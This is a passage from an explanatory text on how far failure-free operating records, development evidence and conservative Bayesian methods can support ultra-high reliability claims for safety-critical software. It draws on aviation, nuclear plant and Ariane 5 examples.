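For s = t, the observer should give the system an even chance of running for as long again without a failure. The chance of lasting ten times as long again is 1 in 11, and the chance of lasting a hundred times as long is about 1%. To give the system a 95% chance of surviving another s hours, the observer needs to have seen 19s hours without a failure. The five hundred factory controllers, with 17.5 million hours between them, have a 50% chance of running for another 17.5 million hours without a failure, but only a 1.7% chance of running for another billion.

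The starting belief is open to criticism. It gives a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures per hour the same weight as a rate between zero and one, which nobody would believe about a real product. Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is rather unrealistic. They therefore also consider observers with real prior knowledge, using a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b. The chance of surviving another s hours becomes

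((b + t)/(b + t + s))ᵃ,

and the original result is the case a = 1, b = 0.

Suppose a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the developers can test it for only a thousand. One observer who would accept the system after a failure-free test has prior beliefs described by a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. This observer gave the system a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test, and the thousand hours raised that to 50%. For another choice of a and b, the chance before the test is 49.9%. Nearly all of the final confidence existed before the test, so the observer needs a good reason for it that doesn't depend on the test.

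### Extrapolating from repairs

A reliability-growth model uses failures as well as successes. Engineers run a program until it fails, repair the fault and run it again. The model fits a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures and predicts the reliability of the latest version, which may have barely run.

These models often work well for modest targets, but they show diminishing returns from further testing. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 seconds after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130. That is less than a fourfold increase, while total running time grew nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 seconds to 74,364. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less.

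Butler and Finelli extended such a curve to the aviation target. They took a program from an earlier experiment whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. To meet the target, a flight-control program that runs ten times a second would need a failure probability per input of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the curve continued in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures depend on the generous assumption that a pattern seen in six repairs holds for another eleven orders of magnitude.

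A worse problem is that the last repair may have introduced a new fault, and there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers this the most serious problem for safety-critical software at any level of reliability. The earlier failures provide no evidence about such a fault. A cautious assessor would therefore restart the count after the repair, which brings back the problem of failure-free running.

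### Voting among separately written versions

Duplicate parts protect an aircraft against hardware failures, but identical copies of a program all have the same faults. Some manufacturers therefore have separate teams write different versions from one specification, and the system uses the majority answer.

Suppose each of three versions fails on one run in a million, so p = 10⁻⁶. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about

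3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

At one run per second, the system fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Testers could show with 95% confidence that a single version meets its target by completing 3 million runs without a failure, which would take five weeks. Confirming 10⁻⁸ per hour directly would take 34,000 years. The gap between five weeks and 34,000 years is due entirely to the assumption that the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

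Experiments have contradicted the assumption that versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, who gave a million inputs to 27 versions of a program. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than independent versions would.

Separately written versions of a program can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, both because different programmers make similar mistakes and because some inputs are harder than others. If one input in a hundred is hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on nothing else, then each version fails on one input in a thousand. If their failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on one in ten thousand, even though neither team influenced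 the other.

Several versions are still better than one. Daniels and Tudor cite Hatton's later analysis of the Knight and Leveson data, which found that three versions with voting were five to nine times as reliable as a single version. That gain is useful, but tiny compared with the gain if the versions failed independently.

It is also very hard to show that a particular set of versions is independent enough. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail 10⁻⁵ times per hour and fail together 10⁻⁷ times per hour. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions were independent would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

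### Trusting the development method

Aviation authorities rely mainly on development evidence, so it matters how much reliability that evidence can support. Littlewood and Strigini treat each past project that used a method as a trial, which succeeded if the product reached the required reliability. If the observer starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then after n successes in n projects the chance that the next one succeeds is

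(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After ten successes, the probability that the eleventh product also succeeds is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that it falls short. This estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, but there is no accepted measure of similarity between software projects. It also assumes that the ten products are known to have succeeded, and establishing that for a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour may take longer than their whole service life.

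In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, combining a good development method with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is stronger evidence, but the proof may contain an error, and the specification may not describe the real aircraft correctly. Later work has examined how much confidence an assessor can gain by assigning some probability to the software having no faults.

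### Does software have a failure rate?

Some engineers deny that a deterministic program can have a failure rate. When Tudor raised this objection on a mailing list, Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, suggested referring to the reliability of the software and its environment as a pair. Tudor (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, still called the idea "somewhat meaningless" because software does not wear out. Littlewood's wording seems good enough for safety purposes, since a program can harm someone only when it is running in some environment.

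Refusing to give software a failure rate can also distort the rest of a safety analysis. Ashmore imagines a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup's failure rate is 10⁻² and C's is 10⁻⁵. Analysts commonly enter an absurdly small figure for the program, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the part to improve. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and backup together contribute 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as C.

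Daniels and Tudor raise a more specific objection, using the example of a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that the date is one of the program's inputs, so a record of past dates provides no evidence about future ones.

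Like the overflowing counter, the example breaks the model's conditions. But an engineer may not know that a program uses the date, and would then get no warning that the calculation is wrong. If real programs often have such hidden dependencies, a failure-free record supports even less than the formulas suggest, which strengthens the 1993 argument. Daniels and Tudor cite both 1993 papers to show how much operating time a statistical claim would need.

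### The flight record

Daniels and Tudor also argue that the situation has improved since 1993. More than 27,000 commercial jets were in service by 2021. They report that no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements correctly. They conclude from nearly 30 years of service that meeting the standard's objectives has been sufficient.

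As worded, that claim leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. Daniels and Tudor include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 in this group. An assessor who wanted to know how often the whole system fails dangerously would have to count such accidents.

Even so, the record is very good. Earlier in the 2015 exchange, Littlewood estimated that critical computer systems on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 had demonstrated a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour over hundreds of millions of hours. This agrees with the zero-failure rule, which requires 300 million failure-free hours to support that figure. The rate is still ten times the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the evidence took decades of passenger flights to collect.

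Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the record extraordinarily impressive and accept that some systems may have reached ultra-high reliability. They deny that anyone could have been highly confident of this before the aircraft entered service. Using the record to support a new aircraft would require evidence that most earlier systems reached 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and that they did so because they followed DO-178B. Even then, they expect the remaining doubt about the next design would leave too high a probability of a catastrophic failure during its lifetime, although testing and early operation could reduce it.

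Littlewood had made the same distinction in 2000. The results limit the reliability that anyone can demonstrate before a system enters service, not the reliability that engineers can achieve. They give no reason to think that an aircraft is unsafe. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini had cited the Bell telephone switches in the United States as complex software that reportedly met a very demanding target of at most three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990.

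If the failure rate is constant and the observer has no strong prior belief, it can be shown mathematically that a clean record cannot by itself support claims far beyond its own length. The claim that no other evidence can fill the gap is weaker, because it is a judgement about the methods people have tried. Butler and Finelli think it very unlikely that anybody will find a way to calculate the reliability of voting systems from quantities that testers can measure, but they do not rule it out.

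### The authors' view in 2011

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and found its basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but after a billion simulated hours the main doubt is now whether the simulator behaves like the real world and whether the program that checks the answers can detect a wrong one.

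They also explained that they had set no general limit on the failure probability that can be demonstrated, though many papers had cited them as setting one at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They thought it absurd to apply one figure to both a few lines of code in a reactor and a national air traffic control system. If they rewrote the paper, they would say more about how confident an assessor can be in a claim, including the chance that the assumptions behind it are wrong.

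Some people who opposed changing DO-178B used Littlewood and Strigini's work to argue that, since nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the standard was right not to require it. Littlewood and Strigini did not welcome this support. They preferred to admit the uncertainty, so that society could decide whether to accept a system with limited evidence, set a looser target for its first years, or not use it.

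Engineers can also design the wider system so that the software can be less reliable. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a software-based system for shutting down the reactor and a much simpler hard-wired one behind it. The original target for the software was a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. Experts agreed that the evidence supported only 10⁻³, and a review of the plant's safety case showed that this was enough. Statistical testing later confirmed the 10⁻³ figure with high confidence.

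In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini noted that some new projects were setting stricter reliability requirements than earlier ones. The required probability of failure per demand was 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B's protection system and 10⁻⁹ for the equivalent system in the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor.

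## Adding design evidence to a failure-free record

Software with no dangerous faults never fails dangerously, however long it runs. If an assessor can justify a 90% probability that a program has no such faults, the program has at least a 90% chance of completing its service life safely, even if that life is a billion hours. The main constructive reply to the limits of testing therefore uses development evidence to support a probability of fault-freeness, and the failure-free record to bound the risk if the program does have a fault.

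Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argue that development evidence is better used to support a claim of fault-freeness than a claimed failure rate. Nobody has a scientific basis for saying that a set of development methods achieves a particular failure rate. But the methods aim to prevent faults, and if the product is simple enough, they may prevent all of them. A claim of fault-freeness also doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. It can therefore still hold when the product is put to a new use, provided the range of inputs and the required responses stay the same, whereas the failure rate may change.

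### Stating only a few beliefs

To apply Bayes' rule, an assessor needs a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test. Few people can honestly supply a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs about the failure rate, then uses the prior that fits them and gives the most pessimistic result.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, were partly responding to the licensing of Sizewell B. Some of the reasoning there had been that if experts were reasonably confident in a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, they could safely treat 10⁻³ as certain. To examine this, suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure on demand is at most y. The worst prior puts all of that confidence at exactly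 y, and all of the doubt on software that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

y(1 − x) + x.

For this to equal 10⁻³ when y is 10⁻⁴, the assessor needs to be 99.91% confident, so the informal reasoning works only for someone who is already almost certain.

A short test helps a great deal, because software that always fails cannot pass even one demand. An assessor who is 99% confident that the probability of failure per demand is at most 0.0005 has to assume 0.0105 before the test, but only 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure. Further successes lower the figure only slightly, and never below 0.0005, because the worst prior gives no probability to lower values. If the assessor also gives some probability to the software having no faults, this lower limit disappears.

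### The bound from a probability of fault-freeness

Let P be the probability that the software has no dangerous fault. If it has one, let q be its probability of failure on each demand. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that a single value of q gives the worst case, so there is no need to consider a spread of values.

The software passes a test of n demands with probability P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ. It passes the test and then m further demands with probability P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of surviving m more demands after a clean test:

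R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].

The method uses the q that makes R smallest. This is an intermediate value, because the test would almost certainly have exposed a fault with a large q, and a fault with a tiny q will probably not cause a failure in the next m demands. For m = n and P = 0.9, faulty software with this q would have had a 49% chance of passing the test, and R is 0.974.

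Suppose the factory controller has handled 3,000 shutdown demands without a failure. The zero-failure rule gives a 95% bound of 10⁻³, and a controller at that bound has a 5% chance of handling another 3,000 without a failure. The first row of the table is for the observer in the previous section who treated all failure rates as equally likely. The other rows give the worst case for three values of P.

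| Belief before the test | Chance of 3,000 more without failure | Chance of 30,000 more | Chance of never failing | Chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 50% | 9% | 0 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| P = 0.1 | 48% | 16% | 10% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| P = 0.5 | 83% | 60% | 50% | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| P = 0.9 | 97% | 93% | 90% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

With P = 0.9, the chance of failure on the next demand is in the SIL 4 band, whereas under Annex D of IEC 61508, 3,000 failure-free demands support only SIL 2. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the figure in the table is an average over the assessor's beliefs and Annex D uses a 95% bound. But the record is the same in every row, so the improvement from one row to the next comes entirely from P.

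It is easy to choose a prior that only looks cautious. An assessor might assume that, if the software is faulty, every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This seems very pessimistic, because it implies that faulty software fails half the time on average. But a handful of successes would rule out most of those probabilities, and the assessor would soon be far too confident in the software.

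A single dangerous failure reduces the probability that the product is fault-free to zero, so the argument no longer holds. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as an advantage, because a company whose supposedly fault-free product fails would normally withdraw it and look for the cause.

### A bound from the number of faults

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, start from an estimate of how many faults the software has. Consider one fault that causes failures at a rate λ per hour. The chance that it stays hidden for T hours is exp(−λT), so after T hours its expected contribution to the failure rate is

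λ exp(−λT).

This is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). A fault with a higher rate would probably have appeared already, and one with a lower rate contributes little. With N faults, the expected failure rate is therefore at most

N/(eT).

For ten faults and a million hours of use, the bound is 10 ÷ 2,718,000, or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. The zero-failure rule gives 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the same hours, so the fault-based bound is lower only if there are eight faults or fewer. Unlike the zero-failure rule, it allows failures in the record, as long as engineers fix the faults that caused them.

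The derivation assumes that inputs keep the same frequencies, that engineers detect and correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that removing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that breaking these assumptions often does limited harm in the long run. If a repair introduces a new fault, operating time for that fault counts only from the repair, and the difference becomes small after enough further use. Poor diagnosis is more serious, because if each fault has to cause five failures before anyone finds it, the bound is five times higher.

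Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with records from several real and experimental systems. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound predicted, and the one that was much shorter came from a faulty correction. Data from telephone exchanges fitted the bound less well, apparently because each new installation used the software differently. For most of the industrial data, they had to guess N by adding 50% to the number of faults already found. Someone assessing a new product would have to estimate N without a count of faults already found.

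Their follow-up, *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, considers programs that probably have no faults, so N is less than 1. With an average of 0.1 faults, 3,000 demands give 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, close to the 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ in the table for P = 0.9.

### A simple channel behind a complex one

Many safety systems have two channels, either of which can make the plant safe. At Sizewell B, the software-based system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to believe it is fault-free, but the hard-wired system behind it might be simple enough for that. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses this difference to avoid the problem that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

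Let pA be the chance that the complex channel fails on a demand, and pB the chance that the simple channel has any dangerous fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume, very pessimistically, that if the simple channel has a fault, it fails whenever the complex one does. The chance that both fail is then at most

pA × pB.

Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities would be wrong, because some inputs are hard for both. But whether the simple channel contains a fault does not depend on the input.

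An assessor doesn't know pA and pB exactly, and the same misunderstanding of the safety requirements could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes common to both channels. With 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for the complex channel and 10⁻² for the simple one, the total is

10⁻⁵ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻²) = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

C accounts for half of this total. The book chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the example with a simple channel that is ten times less likely to be faulty, and the total falls only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

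Common-cause failures do occur. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer controlling the fuel pumps prevented its commands from reaching them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to suppress its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed, so the check depended on the system it was checking.

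*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) handles dependent beliefs differently, by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The claim is very strong, but a 15% doubt would be hard to accept for a reactor.

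### Building up confidence in service

Aircraft have to enter service before they have a long operating record. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that certification can proceed in stages. Development evidence and perhaps a thousand test flights support confidence in the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If no failures occur in that time, that record becomes evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger. They think this explains how aviation software certification already works. In their view, the extra objectives that DO-178C sets for more critical software increase the certifier's confidence that the software has no faults, rather than establishing a lower failure rate.

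Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, considers what happens if there are faults and engineers fix them. Suppose that, after each failure, they have a probability p_fix of finding and correcting the fault. A fault then causes 1/p_fix failures on average before it is gone. If each failure leads to an accident with probability p_acc, then N faults cause at most

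N × p_acc / p_fix

accidents on average over the life of the whole fleet. Bishop's example has one dangerous fault, a one-in-ten chance of fixing it after each failure, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a failure leads to an accident. That gives ten failures and 0.01 accidents, no matter how large the fleet is or how often the software fails at first.

The result assumes that the airline grounds its fleet during each attempted repair. If the aircraft keep flying during three-month repairs, and the software starts with 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, Bishop's expected number of accidents rises to 0.021. Bishop divides this by 16 million flight hours to get an average of 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, close to the aviation target. But the stated sales and usage produce only about 7.9 million hours in five years, so the average should be about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, still far below the 10⁻⁷ expected without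 repairs.

Averaging over the fleet's life hides the higher risk to early passengers. Until someone fixes the fault, they face an accident rate of up to 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target. Bishop acknowledges this, notes that standards and regulators do not accept such arguments, and suggests using the calculation to support a claim of zero faults, in case that claim is wrong. This seems the right use for it, since a regulator could hardly approve an aircraft because later passengers will be safer.

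### Where does the probability come from?

All these methods need an estimate of how likely the software is to be faulty, or of how many faults it has. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a fault in a simple, thoroughly verified channel, but they also say there is "no experience" in assessing such probabilities.

One possible source for the probability that a product is fault-free is the developer's earlier products. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule in the previous section, eight fault-free products in a row would justify a probability of 0.9 that the ninth is fault-free. But nobody can know that the eight were fault-free, however long they ran without a failure. Another possible source is the share of faults that a verification method usually catches, but calculating that share also requires knowing how many faults the method missed.

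Strigini and Povyakalo reply that the earlier products need not have been perfect. Long, failure-free service can show that their failure probabilities were probably very close to zero, and the calculation can use a tiny value in place of zero. The guarantee then holds only for a limited number of demands, because even a tiny failure probability matters over enough of them. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) applies conservative Bayesian inference to the same problem. It uses the operation of similar earlier systems to support the probability of fault-freeness itself, though an assessor still has to decide which systems are similar.

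Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers directly, for example, how many of 100 systems that had met a certain group of DO-178C objectives would ever fail because of the kind of mistake those objectives are meant to catch. They also suggested counting how many such systems had never failed in that way. They admitted that both approaches have weaknesses. People become good at estimating probabilities when they learn whether their judgements were right, and certifiers rarely find out.

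These replies are most convincing for a small program from a developer with good records and a long series of similar products. They offer little to the maker of the five hundred controllers, which has no development evidence and so no good argument for a high P, and the table shows that a P of 0.1 helps very little.

The methods are still useful for checking other people's claims. A regulator can calculate the worst case from the beliefs a supplier can justify and compare it with the supplier's prediction. The difference is the part of the prediction that depends on unsupported assumptions.

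### Results from 2025

Researchers had solved conservative Bayesian inference mostly for special cases. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for software that acts on demand. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of ranges and states a belief about each. The solution also covers records that include failures.

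Salako and Muhammad's examples show how much a complete prior can add without anyone noticing. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46. Salako and Muhammad then kept only how much belief that prior places in each of three ranges of failure probability, and assumed the worst about everything else. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where they set the boundaries between the ranges.

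The paper is also relevant to the dispute over whether to restart the count after a repair. Littlewood and Wright had found in 1997 that keeping the failure in the record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more conservative. In the example with the complete prior, one failure raises the total requirement to 9,229 demands. Restarting the count after that failure would require at most 9,204 in total, because the failure must have come within the first 4,602 demands and the new count would need another 4,602.

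Salako and Muhammad leave open how best to turn varied evidence into the few beliefs the method needs. They also assume that the outcome of each demand is independent of the last. If one success makes another more likely, 3,000 in a row are weaker evidence than they would be under independence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures could, in the worst case, lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims".

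## Ariane 5 and a reused operating system: when past use differs from new use

Every calculation so far, except the one for the claim that a program has no faults, assumes that the new use will resemble the old one. The operational profiles of the two uses must match. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, calls an operational profile "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used".

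Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, give a simple way to see how a changed profile affects a program's failure rate. The overall rate is the average of the program's rates in each mode of operation, weighted by the share of time it spends in each. Suppose the five hundred factory controllers run steadily nearly all the time, while the chemical company's reactor works in batches and often starts up and shuts down. The failure rates in this table are invented.

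| Mode | Failures per hour in this mode | Share of time in the factories | Share of time at the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 10⁻⁸ | 99.9% | 90% |
| Start-up and shutdown | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% | 10% |
| Overall failures per hour | | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The same code fails 50 times as often at the reactor as in the factories. The factory controllers would have a 70% chance of running for their 17.5 million hours without a failure. That failure-free record would give a 95% upper bound of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is correct for the factories but about six times too low for the reactor.

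### The first flight of Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to software carried over almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out the rocket's orientation and movement. One of its functions aligned the system before launch and had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4 had needed the extra time in case the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, because a full realignment took 45 minutes or more. Launch crews had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it.

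The alignment function calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds into the flight sequence the value became too large to convert. The backup unit's computer detected an error and shut down. The active unit had identical software and did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

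The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

The engineers had analysed every operation that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. Protecting all seven would have used more computing time, and the project wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%, so they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning. The project partners had even agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

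On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight. The unprotected conversion therefore worked every time, and another hundred successful flights would have provided no evidence about larger values. According to Lions, the original designers had not fully understood what values the variable might take after lift-off. Their assumption was true for Ariane 4, so nothing in that rocket's flight record showed that they had made one.

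The good record may also have made people less likely to check the software. The board presumed that the project kept the unnecessary function because it seemed unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. The project originally planned to include the real inertial units in its simulations of a complete flight, but in 1992 it decided to simulate their output instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments for this decision, but saw a definite risk in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the units.

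A single realistic test would have been better evidence than the whole Ariane 4 record. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way. The supplier could have done a similar test before the launch by feeding simulated accelerometer signals into the unit while rotating it on a turntable.

### Does Ariane 5 refute statistical arguments?

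*Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (Bishop, 2013) quotes a mailing-list argument about the Ariane 5 accident. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, thought the accident disproved the assumption that successful hours of use can justify a claim of safety. Ladkin replied that the accident only showed what happens when someone ignores the method's conditions, since the inputs on Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 did not overlap at all.

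Ladkin's description depends on what counts as an input. In the first seconds of flight, Ariane 5 presumably produced many of the same individual values as Ariane 4. But if a whole flight counts as one input, as it should for software that responds to a changing trajectory, no Ariane 4 flight was an example of an Ariane 5 flight. Ladkin is right that the method does not permit the inference. Leveson's point still matters in practice, because experienced Ariane engineers did not notice that the condition no longer held.

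### An operating system with 100 million hours

In the Ariane case, somebody could have compared two predicted trajectories. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client for whom even comparing past use with new use is difficult. The client wants to use a real-time operating system, which is designed to respond within fixed time limits, for a SIL 3 function that runs continuously. The operating system has about 100 million failure-free hours.

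An operating system's response to a request can depend on which programs ran earlier, how much memory they left free and the order in which messages arrived. Two identical requests made an hour apart may therefore be different inputs, so Ladkin and Littlewood count everything the system receives from start-up to shut-down as one input.

Such an input almost never occurs twice. Consider a system that receives only one on/off signal, which it reads once a second. A single minute of readings has 2⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹⁸. The client's 100 million hours contain only 6 billion minutes, so even if every minute were different, the logs would cover less than one sequence in a hundred million. A real operating system receives many signals and may run for months.

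The timing of each event also matters. A log normally records clock times, which never recur, so someone would have to convert them into intervals that could recur. Ladkin and Littlewood leave open how to do this.

A restart may not clear the system's memory. Linux leaves part of its memory uninitialised when it starts, and uses the contents to help generate random numbers. Ladkin and Littlewood repeat a story about someone who set that memory to zero, after which the random-number generator and some important functions that relied on it stopped working properly. If data left in memory by one run can affect the next, the runs may not be independent.

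Ladkin and Littlewood then say that the new use must present exactly the same small set of inputs as the old, and they cannot see how anyone could demonstrate this. That seems stricter than the mathematics requires. A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a random sample of 1,000 of them, without interviewing anyone twice. Likewise, the formula for a clean record assumes that past and future runs come from the same distribution, but individual runs do not have to repeat. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, comes closer to this by asking for conditions that are "statistically identical".

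If no run ever repeats, the client cannot show that the old and new logs come from the same distribution by comparing them run by run. The client needs some other reason to believe it, such as the same machine doing the same job with the same programs. This might be possible for an operating system inside one model of medical pump. It is much harder for one that thousands of customers use in different ways, and Strigini and Littlewood note that operating systems have dramatically different profiles from one user to another. Yet Annex D of IEC 61508, in a sentence that Ladkin quotes with an exclamation mark, calls its statistical approach "particularly appropriate" for operating systems.

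### One rare input and one hidden dependency

Even if the client finds a very similar use, one difference can still defeat the claim. The maintenance mode described earlier suspends the safety function. If the new installation accidentally produces the combination that switches this mode on, and does so once every 10,000 hours, the function fails at a rate of at least 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is a thousand times the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷, whether the operating history contains 100 million hours or 100 billion.

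The client may have no way of anticipating this. The software's developer and maintenance staff know the combination but may not have told the client. An insider who knew it could deliberately disable the function, and an operating history provides no evidence about how often that will happen.

The software that failed when assessors switched on a GPS jammer is a harder case, because its developers did not know about the dependency either. They had deliberately avoided GPS and had not used any outside code they knew relied on it. A log of the software's official inputs would not have included the satellite signal. If every earlier site had good reception, the operating history would look the same whether or not the software needed GPS.

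### Rescaling a bound to a new profile

The formulas in IEC 61508 assume that past and new use have equal input distributions, but its proven-in-use clause accepts sufficiently similar conditions. It is almost impossible to demonstrate that the distributions are equal, and showing that they are similar does not establish how much a given difference matters. Strigini and Littlewood warned that an error in the assumed distribution can in theory make a reliability estimate wrong by any amount. They mentioned claims that realistic errors usually have small effects, but did not think there was enough experience to rely on those claims.

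A third option is to accept that the profiles differ and calculate how much weaker the evidence becomes. Bishop (2002) does this in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, starting from the earlier bound of N/(eT) for a program with N faults after T hours or runs. Bishop divides the code into segments that each run from start to finish without branching, and measures how often each segment runs under the old and new profiles. If a segment runs ten times as often in the new use, Bishop assumes that any fault in it will cause failures ten times as often.

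Nobody knows which segments contain the faults, so Bishop assumes that every line of code is equally likely to have one. The factor by which the bound increases is then the average of the segments' ratios, weighted by their length:

S = Σ (Lⱼ/L) × (new rateⱼ/old rateⱼ),

where Lⱼ is the number of lines in segment j and L is the number in the whole program.

Bishop's simplest example has three segments of ten lines each. The first always runs, and the program then takes one of two branches.

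| Segment | Executions per run, old use | Executions per run, new use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Branch A | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| Branch B | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Average | | | 17.2 |

With ten faults and a million runs, the bound rises from 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ failures per run. Branch B causes nearly all of the increase, because faults in that branch had few chances to appear in the old use. If use instead changes from an even split to an uneven one, the ratios are 1, 1.98 and 0.02, which average 1, so the bound does not change.

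Bishop tested the method on a program that decides when to shut down a reactor. After 10,000 runs with input values concentrated in the middle of their ranges, a switch to values near the extremes multiplied the bound by 346. After 10,000 runs with all values equally likely, the same switch multiplied it by only 1.21. The program had 12 known faults, so Bishop could also calculate how often it would fail after a switch between the middle-heavy and even profiles. The calculated failure rate stayed below the rescaled bound in both directions.

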